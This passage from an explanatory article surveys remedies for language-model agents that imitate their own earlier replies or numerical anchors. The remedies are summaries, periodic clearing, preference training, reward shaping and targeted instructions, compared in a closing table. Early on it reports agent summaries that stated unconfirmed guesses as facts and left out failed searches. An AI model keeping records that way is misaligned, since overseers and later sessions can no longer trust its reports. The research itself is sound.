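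The researchers suspect that errors in the summaries misled the agent. They read the summaries from 15 failed attempts and found that ten presented uncertain claims as facts and seven left out important searches that had failed. One summary listed a television series as matching all the criteria, but also included a note that one criterion was unconfirmed. When the agent kept the record of its last six rounds along with the summary, it gave early answers in only 30.8% of cases, and 63.3% of those were right. The original record probably let the agent check the summary's claims.

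Saved notes carry the same risk from one conversation to another. A note may record a guess as a fact, and if the developer has deleted the original conversation, the model can't tell how strong the evidence was. Notes are safer if they separate what the agent observed from what it concluded, and record what it tried without success.

### Training against inertia

Retraining can reduce a model's tendency to follow its earlier replies without removing them. Wan and colleagues did this with preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another. It works as follows:

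1. At some point in a task, the model chooses an action twice, once with a long history and once with only the last few rounds.
2. The researchers discard the pair if the two actions are the same. Otherwise they mark the short-history action as preferred.
3. The agent carries out the long-history action. The next example therefore starts from a situation that imitation may have made worse.
4. Training raises the probability of the preferred action relative to the other one.

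For each action, let r be its probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the original model, with the short history as context in both cases. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log r(short-history action) − log r(long-history action)])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds to the difference. At the start, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the other. The method needs no scores from the environment because it assumes the short-history action is usually better.

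This training adjusted a number of parameters equal to only 0.4% of the model's total. With the full history, it raised Qwen3-8B's average from 54.4 to 59.0, much less than periodic clearing alone, which raised it to 68.9. Combining the two raised it to 72.5. With clearing, retraining raised Llama-3.1-8B's average only from 59.2 to 59.8. The training examples came from the same eight environments as the tests, so the results are weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks, although Qwen3-8B's scores on two general knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed.

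Chen and colleagues, who studied contextual inertia, used the model's own performance on complete questions as a guide. They chose conversations in which the model did worse than when it received all the facts in one message. The model wrote several final replies to each conversation, and each reply earned this reward:

reward = 1 if correct, otherwise 0, + (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k) / G

Here G is the number of replies, k is the number of tokens in the reply, and each p is the probability the original model would have given that token after seeing all the facts in one message. For a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and its cube root is about 0.71. A reply scores higher if it resembles what the model would have said without the earlier conversation. Dividing by G keeps this term small, so that correctness matters most.

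Training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77.2% to 90.3% on mathematics problems whose facts arrived one at a time, and from 81.4% to 89.8% when the user corrected wrong facts. Coding also improved, from 37.0% to 55.2%, although all the training conversations were about mathematics. Across the four models tested, ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers achieved about 60% to 90% of the average gain. But a version that used only the resemblance to a single-message reply did about as well as the full method, which makes it useful when no program can check the answer.

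The method cannot teach a model to solve a problem that it fails even when it has all the facts. It trains the model to recover from poor earlier replies, whereas another approach trains it to wait until it has enough information to answer. The two approaches gave similar results when facts arrived gradually, but waiting can't help when the user starts with a complete but wrong set of facts, because the model has no reason to wait.

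Training against numerical anchors has been less successful so far. Huang and colleagues trained their two models on unbiased conversations, and the share of anchored questions fell from 34.7% to 33.3% in Llama and 40% to 37% in Qwen. These figures somewhat understate the effect because the averages include the original results for the questions used in training.

### When reasoning and precise instructions help

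Some capable models do respond well to remedies that leave the earlier text in place instead of deleting it. Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3's thinking mode, and a rule for switching tools helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro abandon tools that had stopped working.

The more successful instructions described something the model could do, such as moving to another group of tools after a failure or working out criteria before giving a number, while "Think cautiously" describes no particular step. Lord, Lepper and Preston similarly found that people benefited from a specific question but not from a request to be fair. The step also has to be within the model's ability. Sinha and colleagues' self-check was precise but required a long recalculation, and the rule about switching tools barely helped MiMo-V2.5.

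Reasoning may sometimes work much as deletion does, by leading the model away from the earlier text. This seems to have happened with Qwen3 in the lookup-and-add task. A model can't avoid its earlier work so easily when the task requires building on it.

The table compares the remedies by what they rely on and how they have performed in models.

| Remedy | What it relies on | Evidence in models |
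|---|---|---|
| Warning or request for care | Correcting for an influence | Usually weak; a specific warning helped o1 in negotiations |
| Considering the opposite | Bringing neglected facts to mind | Structured reasoning reduced two-step anchoring in two small models but not the effect of irrelevant numbers |
| Second look in the same conversation | New errors that differ from the old ones | More anchoring in both small models; mixed results for self-checks |
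| Break | Forgetting misleading ideas | Waiting alone cannot change the model's input |
| Accountability | Concern about an audience's judgement | Not tested in these remedy trials |
| Separate samples | Errors that differ between calls | Reduces random error but not the effect of an anchor that every call contains |
| Deleting or hiding text | Control over the model's input | Reduced self-conditioning; can remove useful information |
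| Relabelling an answer | The model's response to the assistant label | Lowered overconfidence in six open models and GPT-5.2 |
| Periodic clearing | Breaking a chain of imitation | Raised Qwen3-8B's average from 54.4 to 68.9; hurt GPT-4o-mini in two environments |
| Summaries and notes | An accurate record of earlier work | Similar to clearing on average for Qwen3-8B; can turn guesses into facts |
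| Retraining | A lasting change in the weights | Large gains in some conversations; small gains against numerical anchors |
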